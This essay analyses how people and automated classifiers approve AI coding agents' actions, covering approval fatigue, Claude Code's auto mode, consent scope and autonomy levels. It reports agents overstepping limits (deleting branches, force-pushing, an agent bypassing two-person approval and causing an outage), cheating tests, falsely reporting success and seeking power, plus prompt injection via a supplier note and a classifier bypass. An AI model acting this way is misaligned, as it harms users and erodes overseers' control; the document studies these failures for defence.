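In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because if 99 per cent of an agent's commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent. The experiment is more informative because every tester faced a command they should have refused.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them for a whole piece of work. A plan describes the intended work in terms the user cares about, before the work starts, when it is still easy to change. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring another design, so the figure doesn't measure the share of dangerous plans they would catch.

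Developers describe themselves as more careful than the experiment suggests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent that they skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One developer they interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

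### How far to trust the experiment

The testers were not working on their own code, and a wrong approval could not delete their files or get them fired. Someone who runs an agent on a company's live database has more at stake and may read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more attentive, and the commands were clearly dangerous rather than subtly wrong.

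Anthropic also sells the automated alternative, and it published these results to explain why it was making that alternative the default. In a blog post that borrows Anthropic's title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automated check would still have let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through.

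Anthropic's data come from real use, so the stakes were not artificial. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

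Research from outside the company supports this. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the automatic tests missed the fault, participants found and fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had time to inspect and run the code, so they missed faults partly because nothing looked wrong, not only because of a stream of prompts.

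Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is reasonable if the reviews are rare and someone has time for them. The experiment gives no reason to expect much from a review that is just one more prompt in a long session, since five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on.

### What a prompt leaves out

Some harmful requests look harmless even to a careful reader. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks whether it may send report.csv to the auditor. Nothing in the prompt looks wrong, because the recipient is correct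 and the file name is ordinary.

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, six of which were harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
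| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For the invoices, the last version quoted the instruction to send only totals and stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance.

People who saw the short description refused 45 per cent of harmful requests, over three times the share in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks and the people differed, but some of the gap is probably because harmful requests were more common here, making up half of those the volunteers saw. Even the best prompt might do much worse if only one request in a thousand were harmful. That prompt also took twice as long to read as the short description, so a user could answer fewer of them in a day.

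Programmers face a similar problem when they approve an agent's commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 reports, users had turned approvals off, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves all the code inside the script.

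### When a prompt is worth showing

The earlier inequality compared a person's judgement with the machine's. For an approval prompt, where the person can only allow or refuse an action, a simpler calculation will do. Suppose that a share b of the agent's actions would cause harm, that the person refuses a share h of the harmful ones, and that each harmful action costs L. On average, a prompt then prevents a loss of

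b × h × L

Against this stand the cost c of reading and answering the prompt, and the cost of good actions that the person wrongly refuses. If the person refuses a share f of the good actions and each such refusal costs G, the prompt is worth showing when

bhL > c + (1 − b)fG

Suppose b is 0.01 and L is €1,000. With Anthropic's average of 0.136 for h, the prompt prevents a loss of 0.01 × 0.136 × 1,000 = €1.36. With the automated check's 0.89, the loss prevented would be €8.90.

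The costs here are invented. Suppose the interruption costs €0.50, and the person refuses 3 per cent of good actions, at a cost of €10 per refusal. The right-hand side is then 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.03 × 10, or about €0.80.

| Who reviews the action | h | Loss prevented | Gain after costs of €0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, early in a session | 0.17 | €1.70 | €0.90 |
| Person, on average | 0.136 | €1.36 | €0.56 |
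| Person, after 50 prompts | 0.05 | €0.50 | −€0.30 |
| Automated check | 0.89 | €8.90 | €8.10 |

The same prompt is worth showing in the morning and not worth showing in the afternoon. (The last row charges the automated check as much as a person, although it interrupts nobody.)

A company might want both the check and the person. In the experiment, people added 6 refusals in 1,053 to what the check had blocked, so also asking them about every action would prevent a further loss of only about €0.06 per prompt, while each prompt costs €0.80.

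A rate of one harmful action in 100 is probably too pessimistic for most work. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a prompt with an h of 0.136 pays for itself only when the possible loss exceeds about €59,000. A prompt could therefore be worthwhile before an agent wipes a customer database, but not before it runs a test.

The calculation also treats h as fixed, although it depends on how many prompts people see and how often they find something wrong. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each one, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. Given 125 actions, many deliberately hard to judge, a system that referred 64 per cent of them to the reviewer let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through, while a system that referred all of them let 57 per cent through.

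No people took part, and the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Anthropic's figures support that assumption, but not the idea that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. Turan also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by having the agent make dozens of harmless requests before the harmful one.

### Rules that users write themselves

If people are bad at answering prompts, they might do better by setting rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August on 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, from sorting email to booking a ride to the airport. Eleven were needed for the user's request. The other seven went beyond it and included buying a lounge pass, reading private messages and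 permanently deleting an old timesheet.

One group approved or refused every action. A second group approved or refused only the actions that an AI model had decided needed a person's approval, which included all seven unrequested ones. A third group first wrote rules for whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never proceed with each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

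| | Person asked every time | AI model chose when to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the first group, not the second, remained statistically reliable.

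Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most rules left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 148 unrequested actions that the assistant carried out in this group, users approved 133 when asked, and a rule allowed the other 15. People didn't always keep to what they had said before. In 56 cases, someone had said that the assistant should never take that kind of action on its own but had then written an "ask first" rule. They approved the action in 24 of those cases when it came up.

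People were reluctant to write firm rules partly because the categories were broad. A ban on spending would have blocked the ride to the airport as well as the lounge pass. But only 10 of 35 people banned access to private information, even though nothing the user had requested required it. They could not have known in advance that this ban would not interfere with the requests.

It is less clear why this group approved more when asked. They may have felt their rules already protected them, but the study can't test this. People in all three groups reported feeling equally in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much they blocked.

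An unrequested action is also not necessarily harmful. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and some may have welcomed a $12 insurance policy. The study measures how well people kept the assistant to its task, with no real money or messages involved. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them.

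### Fewer and larger decisions

Showing people fewer prompts won't help if the remaining ones are no easier to judge. In Yan's study, the group whose AI model chose when to ask saw 8 fewer prompts than the group that decided everything, but blocked no more of the unrequested actions. Eighteen prompts in two minutes may be too few to tire anyone. The result still suggests that a designer should change what people decide as well as how often.

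A system can ask a person to check a stretch of work instead of each step. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, observed that people who check an agent's work confirm the result, look for the error, correct it and have the agent redo what followed. Checking late leaves more to redo, while checking constantly wastes time when nothing is wrong. Their method places checks where they minimise the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, it cut the time by 13.5 per cent compared with checking only at the end, and 81 per cent preferred it. The test did not compare the method with checking at every step or measure whether it prevented harm.

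Approving a plan is a larger decision still, and the 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people do engage with plans. Approving plans also fits how developers already work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that they did little monitoring while an agent worked, and put more effort into setting limits, planning with the agent and reviewing the results. But a user who approves "clear out the old backups" has not seen which folder the agent will delete. Approving a plan therefore works best if the agent must ask again before departing from it, and if detecting a departure doesn't depend on the user's memory.

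Designers can also save prompts for irreversible actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks clearly dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones, and asks a person about the rest. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they are reversible. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, which amounts to moving from level 5 to level 6. Developers seem ready for this division, since 76.6 per cent of those Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they already look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

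Asking only about the riskiest actions could bring a considerable gain. Suppose that one action in 100 is harmful, with the same costs as before. Asking about all 100 prevents an average loss of €136 and costs €80, a gain of €56. If the system instead asks only about the 20 it rates riskiest, the harmful one is among them nine times out of ten, and the person, being less tired, refuses it 17 per cent of the time, then asking prevents an average loss of €153 and costs €16, a gain of €137. The weak point is the sorting, because a system that is too strict would ask about every email and one that is too lenient would let the raw invoices go to the auditor.

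Companies could also insert harmless test prompts, as Anthropic did, to keep people alert, but experience with rare targets is discouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also led to more false alarms. Any effect may also fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people caught 12 of 24 hidden faults right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an occasional obvious failure won't keep people careful for long.

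Test prompts are more useful for measuring h. A company that replaces one prompt in a few hundred with a test can learn within months what share of dangerous commands its staff would approve, on their own work and with their usual workload. If they would approve 95 per cent, a click on "allow" is not proof that a person was in control. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control.

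## Approval by a second machine

A company that doesn't expect people to read every prompt can have another program answer for them. Anthropic introduced this in Claude Code in March 2026 as a setting called auto mode. OpenAI's Codex, Qwen Code and Cursor now have automated approvers too. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, presents Cursor's version as a way to avoid asking people too often.

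The approver mostly has to stop agents that are trying to help but go further than the user intended. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another copied an engineer's access token to a computer cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database.

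### Rules first, then a classifier

Many actions never reach the classifier, the AI model that stands in for the person. Fixed rules let the agent read and search files, and edit files in the project folder, where the user can normally undo a bad edit. Users can add rules that allow or forbid particular commands, though auto mode ignores any permission that would allow nearly everything. Most other actions, including commands that could delete data or send it elsewhere, go to the classifier.

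The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly allows or blocks an action, and blocks it when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reasons through the case and can overrule it. Danger alone is not enough to block an action, since a user may really want to delete a database. The classifier therefore checks the action against a list of forbidden kinds of action and a list of exceptions, then considers whether the user authorised it. Anthropic instructs it to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

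After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In the March design, an unattended job stopped at either limit because there was no user to ask. According to Anthropic's November documentation, Claude Code now refuses the action but lets such a job continue.

### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's reasons

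The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanation of it. An agent might mistakenly state that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. A classifier that relied on this explanation would be relying on the judgement it is supposed to check.

Anthropic also withholds from the classifier what the agent has read, such as web pages, because that material may contain hostile instructions. In the company's tests, adding the agent's explanations and the material it had read made the classifier worse at detecting overreach. When the classifier was given only the agent's actions, without the user's words, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked some that the user had clearly requested.

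Withholding results from the classifier can keep it from recognising a wrongful action. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel a job, and the agent looks through a list and proposes to cancel job 4417. The classifier hasn't seen the list, so it can't tell whose job that is. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a reconstructed checker that could run on different AI models. Even when the request stated whose jobs the agent could cancel, the checker approved 60 per cent of the wrongful cancellations. When it could also read the results of the agent's searches, it approved 4 per cent.

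Ordinary software can partly solve this by supplying the missing fact. Claude Code now checks a project for unsaved changes before running a command that could discard them, and passes the result to the classifier, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

### The first error rates

Anthropic published results for the first stage alone and for the two stages together.

| Test | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
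|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from staff use | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40, but more than doubled the share of overreaching actions that got through. Someone at Anthropic had to decide that this was a good trade. It was probably a good one for most users, who would soon abandon a tool that blocked one ordinary action in twelve.

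The 17 per cent figure represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

The chance of a wrongful block also grows with the number of actions in a session. At 0.4 per cent per action, a session with 26 actions has about a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one. At the software company Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions included a block. Wrongful blocks alone could produce that figure, though Anthropic presents it as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work".

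### Consent to a goal

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, one user asked an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared code, and the classifier treated the request as permission. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

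A request authorises some means of fulfilling it, since delegation would be pointless if every step needed separate consent. A warehouse company that wants a pallet at the dock by four o'clock has agreed to let the vehicle choose among the open aisles, but not to let it cut through an aisle where people are walking, because the company would rather have the pallet late than injure somebody. Someone who wants a result doesn't necessarily accept every consequence of how it is achieved, and usually doesn't know those consequences when making the request.

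An agent may also carry out a task by using or changing something that belongs to somebody else. A user who asks an agent to free up disk space can't consent to the deletion of a colleague's files, even if deleting them is the quickest way to free up the space.

Auto mode now requires fairly specific consent to a dangerous action. If the classifier has blocked a force-push, the user can't lift the block just by saying "you can force-push". The user must also name what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch it would overwrite. The approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", but Claude Code may lose these when it condenses a long conversation, a risk that a written rule avoids.

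A clear statement of what is allowed helps the agent as well as its approver. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the request stated what the agent was authorised to do. Claude Code overreached in 17.1 per cent of cases without the statement and in none with it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested several coding agents on vague instructions, and between 55.8 and 67.8 per cent of runs crossed at least one boundary.

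### Independent tests with vague requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 requests with a clear goal but an unclear target, reach or level of risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0 per cent of those that overreached. Over a third of the 253 were allowed by rule, without the classifier judging them. Among the 160 it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3 per cent of the overreaching actions and blocked 31.9 per cent of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's figure of 17 per cent, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases.

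Yang and colleagues used the same 128 tasks in November to test newer versions of three tools.

| Tool | Overreaching actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each tool checked its own agent's actions, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the tools. But none of the three blocked overreaching actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

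The vagueness of the requests explains the approvers' misses but doesn't fully excuse them. Of the 143 overreaching actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up, so an approver that hadn't received those rules couldn't enforce them. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old test files without saying that it should delete only the user's own. But an approver can still block a deletion when the request leaves open whose files the agent may delete. Anthropic's own design calls for this, and its examples of actions to block include cancelling a job that the agent picked because the name looked similar.

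When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the tools approved only 8 to 26 per cent of the overreaching actions, and wrongful blocks fell to 2 or 3 per cent. In 16 of the remaining misses, Codex's checker rated the user's authorisation as low but approved the action anyway, mostly because the damage would be small or reversible. In these cases, the checker treated a lack of permission as one factor to weigh against others.

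The agents also behaved better when they had the rules from the start, and proposed no overreaching actions in 384 new runs. Ordinary users can't expect such good results, because the researchers took the rules from the answer key. A user would have to guess which rule would matter, and the people in Yan's study who wrote their own rules were not good at this.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

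Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. By late November it was the default for interactive work on every plan, with a few exceptions, such as organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law.

Anthropic supported the change with the experiment with 1,053 testers and its comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database. The rate of harm was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

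Users chose their own setting, so this was not a randomised trial. Those who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves moved dangerous work into the manual group, which could make manual approval look worse even if both methods were equally good. Auto mode could also look worse than it was if people gave it longer jobs with more chances to go wrong.

The percentages also leave out sessions that the safety system didn't flag. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions under each setting, and the system flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automated ones. The published rates would then mean 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 automated ones, which would reverse the result. Anthropic published only the percentages, so nobody outside the company can rule out such a reversal. The sample also covered only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their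 data.

### Anthropic's case and Willison's reservations

Anthropic's best argument for auto mode is that many users weren't reviewing anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and for those users an approver that misses 17 per cent of overreaching actions is still a clear improvement. Anthropic admits that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for users who read every permission prompt carefully.

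Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that protection based on an AI model is inherently unpredictable. He wanted agents to run in a sandbox with fixed rules restricting their access to files and the network. By August he accepted that auto mode was better than constant approval prompts, but he wanted more independent confirmation that it could resist hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

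Anthropic had paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test this, and none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no checks, so the test gives little evidence of what auto mode adds. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had got past the classifier. In a few runs, the classifier then blocked the agent when it tried to stop the harmful program.

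A classifier reduces the number of bad actions, while a sandbox limits the damage from those that get through, and Claude Code lets people use both. Anthropic objects that sandboxes take work to maintain and interfere when an agent needs the network. That is a real problem for an agent that installs software on live servers. But an agent that only edits and tests code in one folder doesn't need the password to the customer database, and withholding it protects the database however badly the classifier performs.

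### Who approved it?

Suppose auto mode lets an agent delete a colleague's branch. No person saw the command, so it is unclear who approved it.

One view is that the user is responsible. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, says in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." This is fair in his case, because he chose auto mode knowingly and checks each action himself when he works on live systems. He has, in a way, authorised the actions in advance, though their range is much vaguer than the FDA would accept in a device maker's plan. Holding users responsible is less fair if they have never opened the settings. Vonk (2026) switched auto mode on by choice in June and accepted the blame for anything that went wrong, but notes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also covers people who never thought about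 it.

For those people, Anthropic has made most of the decision. It wrote the instructions for interpreting consent and the list of forbidden actions, and it accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions. It can also change the list. In March, the default rules stopped an agent from pushing changes straight to a project's main branch, because this skips review by colleagues. The November documentation lists such pushes as allowed, so a user who hasn't read the rules since March may not know that the approver now permits them.

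Employers can make the choice too. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. An employee there who gives a careless instruction should be held responsible for the instruction, but not for the decision to let a classifier interpret it.

Nobody decided on the particular command, but people did decide that commands like it could run without a person's approval. Each of them can blame another. The user can point to the default, the employer to the supplier, and Anthropic to its warning that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, but that won't help the colleague whose branch was deleted, because the classifier approved the deletion. To trace the decision, the company would need a record of approvals that includes the version of the rules in force and the name of whoever chose the setting.

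## Who may raise or lower a system's autonomy

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it gave more autonomy to agents whose users had never opened the settings. A user, an employer or a regulator could have made that choice instead. Each knows different things about an agent, and not all of them benefit from its autonomy or are responsible for the harm it does.

| Who might decide | What they know | What they gain from more autonomy | How they answer for harm |
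|---|---|---|---|
| User | What the task is for | Time, and fewer interruptions | To an employer or customer |
| Deploying organisation | The site, the staff and the cost of an error | Lower labour costs | To customers, staff and courts |
| Developer | How the system works and has failed elsewhere | Sales | Through contracts, product law and reputation |
| Regulator | Incidents at many companies | Little directly | To a government or parliament |
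| The system | Its current inputs | Nothing of its own, though its training may favour finishing tasks | It can't |

Users know best what they want, but they may not notice when something goes wrong. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected types of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and asked 73 experienced users about them. The failures that users rated as more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice. Someone who gives an agent more freedom because they saw no problems for a month may have missed some.

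The deploying organisation usually has the most practical control. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents and found that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on the agent's setup, not only on the underlying model. But the organisation doesn't bear all the harm. In one incident, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access while fixing a bug, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve such changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had not used the agent or agreed to its level of autonomy.

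A regulator can speak for those people, but it can't choose a level for every warehouse. It makes more sense for a regulator or developer to set a maximum, for the organisation to choose a level at or below it for each task and site, and for the user to be allowed to choose a lower one.

### Permission below capability

Zheng and colleagues' framework at ExxonMobil gives the organisation a method for choosing among five Allowed Autonomy Levels for an agent. At A1 the agent does a single bounded task when a person calls it, and at A2 it gives advice. At A3 it acts under supervision, and a person must approve its actions or be able to reverse or mitigate them. At A4 it pursues a goal within fixed limits without anyone approving the steps, and at A5 it runs an operation under policies that people wrote beforehand. The agent's capability level, from C1 to C5, sets the highest permission it may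 have. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company has to redesign the system.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that the company runs one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Each of its agents is at C3, but together they can plan and complete a repair, so the whole system is at C4. The company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is at C3 but only gives advice (A2), because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

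The company can change a system's permission without reassessing its capability. It could start the data system at A2, move it to A3 once there is a dependable way to undo repairs, and return it to A2 if conditions get worse. Zheng and colleagues give no error rates for either system, so the examples explain the company's reasoning but are not evidence that the chosen levels prevent harm. Zheng and colleagues justify A3 for the data system partly because its repairs are reversible, but they also warn of silent faults, which someone would have to notice before reversing them.

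Raising the level also changes who is responsible for a failure. At A3, a supervisor might have stopped the unwanted action. At A4, the cause is more often a badly chosen goal or limit, and at A5 it is the policy or the decision to delegate. A company that moves an agent from A3 to A4 therefore shifts responsibility from the supervisor to whoever sets the goals, and should record that person's name.

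Organisations also need a consistent way to judge risk. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve features, such as reversibility and access to data. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier, so low scores elsewhere can't offset a serious risk. But this means an agent that has long-term memory and can only read files ends up in the same tier as one that can make any payment. A company with nearly all its agents in the top tier still has to work out which of them should have more autonomy.

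### Who may lower the level

A level of autonomy can become too high even if the agent stays the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* lists several causes: a service the agent relies on gets worse, conditions differ from those of the tests, a security control fails, or the people concerned become less willing to accept risk. In the warehouse, a burst pipe would make the vehicle's usual level of autonomy unsafe.

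If there is water on the floor where an autonomous vehicle drives, someone working there will probably see it before the safety officer does. More people should therefore have the right to lower the vehicle's autonomy than to raise it, since an unnecessary restriction usually wastes some time, but unjustified autonomy could kill someone. Any worker might be allowed to restrict the vehicle, while only the safety officer could lift the restriction.

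Lowering a system's autonomy in the middle of a task can itself be dangerous. A car that suddenly returns control to a driver who is reading emails has less autonomy but is no safer, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable. Whoever designs the restriction has to specify a safe place to stop, as the MASS Code does for ships.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine, reversible work and stricter permissions, varying with the risk, for high-stakes work. An agent would automatically lose a permission when it no longer met the conditions. It would also need separate permission to pass a permission on. For example, an agent allowed to edit a customer's records could not let a second agent edit them unless somebody had also allowed it to delegate, and it might first have to consult an outside verifier.

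### Certificates

A company that benefits from an agent's freedom may set the agent's autonomy level too high. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an outside body issue an autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the highest of the paper's five levels at which an agent may operate. The certificate would apply to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. Other agents could read it before working with the certified agent.

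To get a certificate, the developer would submit the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. For an L3 agent, the developer might present evidence that the agent consults its user before every important choice. The certifier would then run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. Feng and colleagues suggest that government bodies, nonprofits or commercial companies could act as certifiers. Commercial certifiers would need supervision, since a developer could choose the most lenient one.

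A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it, with a quicker procedure for minor updates. This suits software that changes a few times a year, but an agent that writes its own tools could invalidate its certificate in the middle of a task. For such an agent, the certifier would have to approve a range of changes in advance, much as the FDA does with a change control plan.

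An outside certifier also knows less about the site than the people who work there. Its certificate is most useful as a maximum, and the warehouse company still has to choose a level within that limit for its own aisles.

### Autonomy earned through a good record

A company can start an agent at a low level of autonomy and give it more freedom as it proves reliable, much as employers do with new staff. An agent that issues refunds might need approval for each one in its first month, and later only for those above €100. The evidence of its reliability comes from the company's own work, so it is more relevant than a general test.

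Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue that a good record can safely expand an agent's autonomy only up to a limit the user has already set. When granting permission, the user fixes a set B of effects that the agent may cause. Later evidence may justify a set P, but the agent may cause only effects in both sets, P ∩ B. If B includes refunds of up to €500, a year without mistakes could raise the agent's limit from €100 to €500, but only a new decision by the user could raise it to €600.

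The user also lists which kinds of change let an agent keep its permission. An agent might keep it after learning a customer's preferences but lose it after switching to another AI model, even if it asks for nothing new. Otherwise a changed agent would be trusted because of what the earlier version had done.

Zhang and Zhang want a fixed ceiling on an agent's autonomy partly because agents often produce the evidence about themselves. A coding agent that writes and passes its own tests has some control over its own promotion. Zhang and Zhang accept such results as a sign of reliability, but for a guarantee of security they require something the agent can't produce, such as an independent evaluation or a person's signature. They prove that changes in an agent can't take it past the ceiling, as long as an outside monitor controls every protected action and the agent can't alter the monitor.

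A ceiling limits the damage but doesn't help anyone decide when to promote an agent. An agent that behaves well on easy tasks may behave worse on hard ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five AI models on three puzzles, each with five levels of difficulty and ways to cheat. Most models cheated more often as the puzzles got harder. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites developers' own figures showing that, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples.

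*SysAdmin* (2026) measured power-seeking, which broadly means trying to gain more access or control than a task needs. The rate was 1.0 per cent in runs of up to five steps and 8.7 per cent in runs of 16 to 20 steps. An agent with these rates would have a 61 per cent chance of completing 50 short jobs without an incident. If its manager then gave it 50 long jobs, the chance would fall to about 1 per cent.

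That calculation is only an illustration, because the rates are averages over several models. Two models clearly sought power more often in longer runs, and four didn't. The number of steps is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since seeking power may itself take extra steps. The puzzle experiment is better evidence on this point because the researchers set the difficulty beforehand.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), small models that had learned to cheat did so less often on a harder set of programming problems, probably because cheating successfully was also harder. This is not very reassuring, since a more capable version of the same model might cheat successfully.

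Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more their failures varied from one attempt to the next. A good record can rule out a mistake that an agent makes every time, but it is much less informative about an occasional one.

A company should test an agent on harder work in a sandbox before allowing it to do that work for real. It should also check how closely people supervised the agent while it built its record. If staff approve most of the dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, a year of approvals is very weak evidence that the agent is safe.

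### Limits that an agent can ignore

An agent can overstep its permissions even when people have chosen them carefully. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and used them to build 286 tasks across ten areas of work and private life. In one example, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete, and the agent deletes some.

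The researchers ran every task with four AI models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in total. They deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible but made sure the task could be finished without it. Agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2 per cent of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and program.

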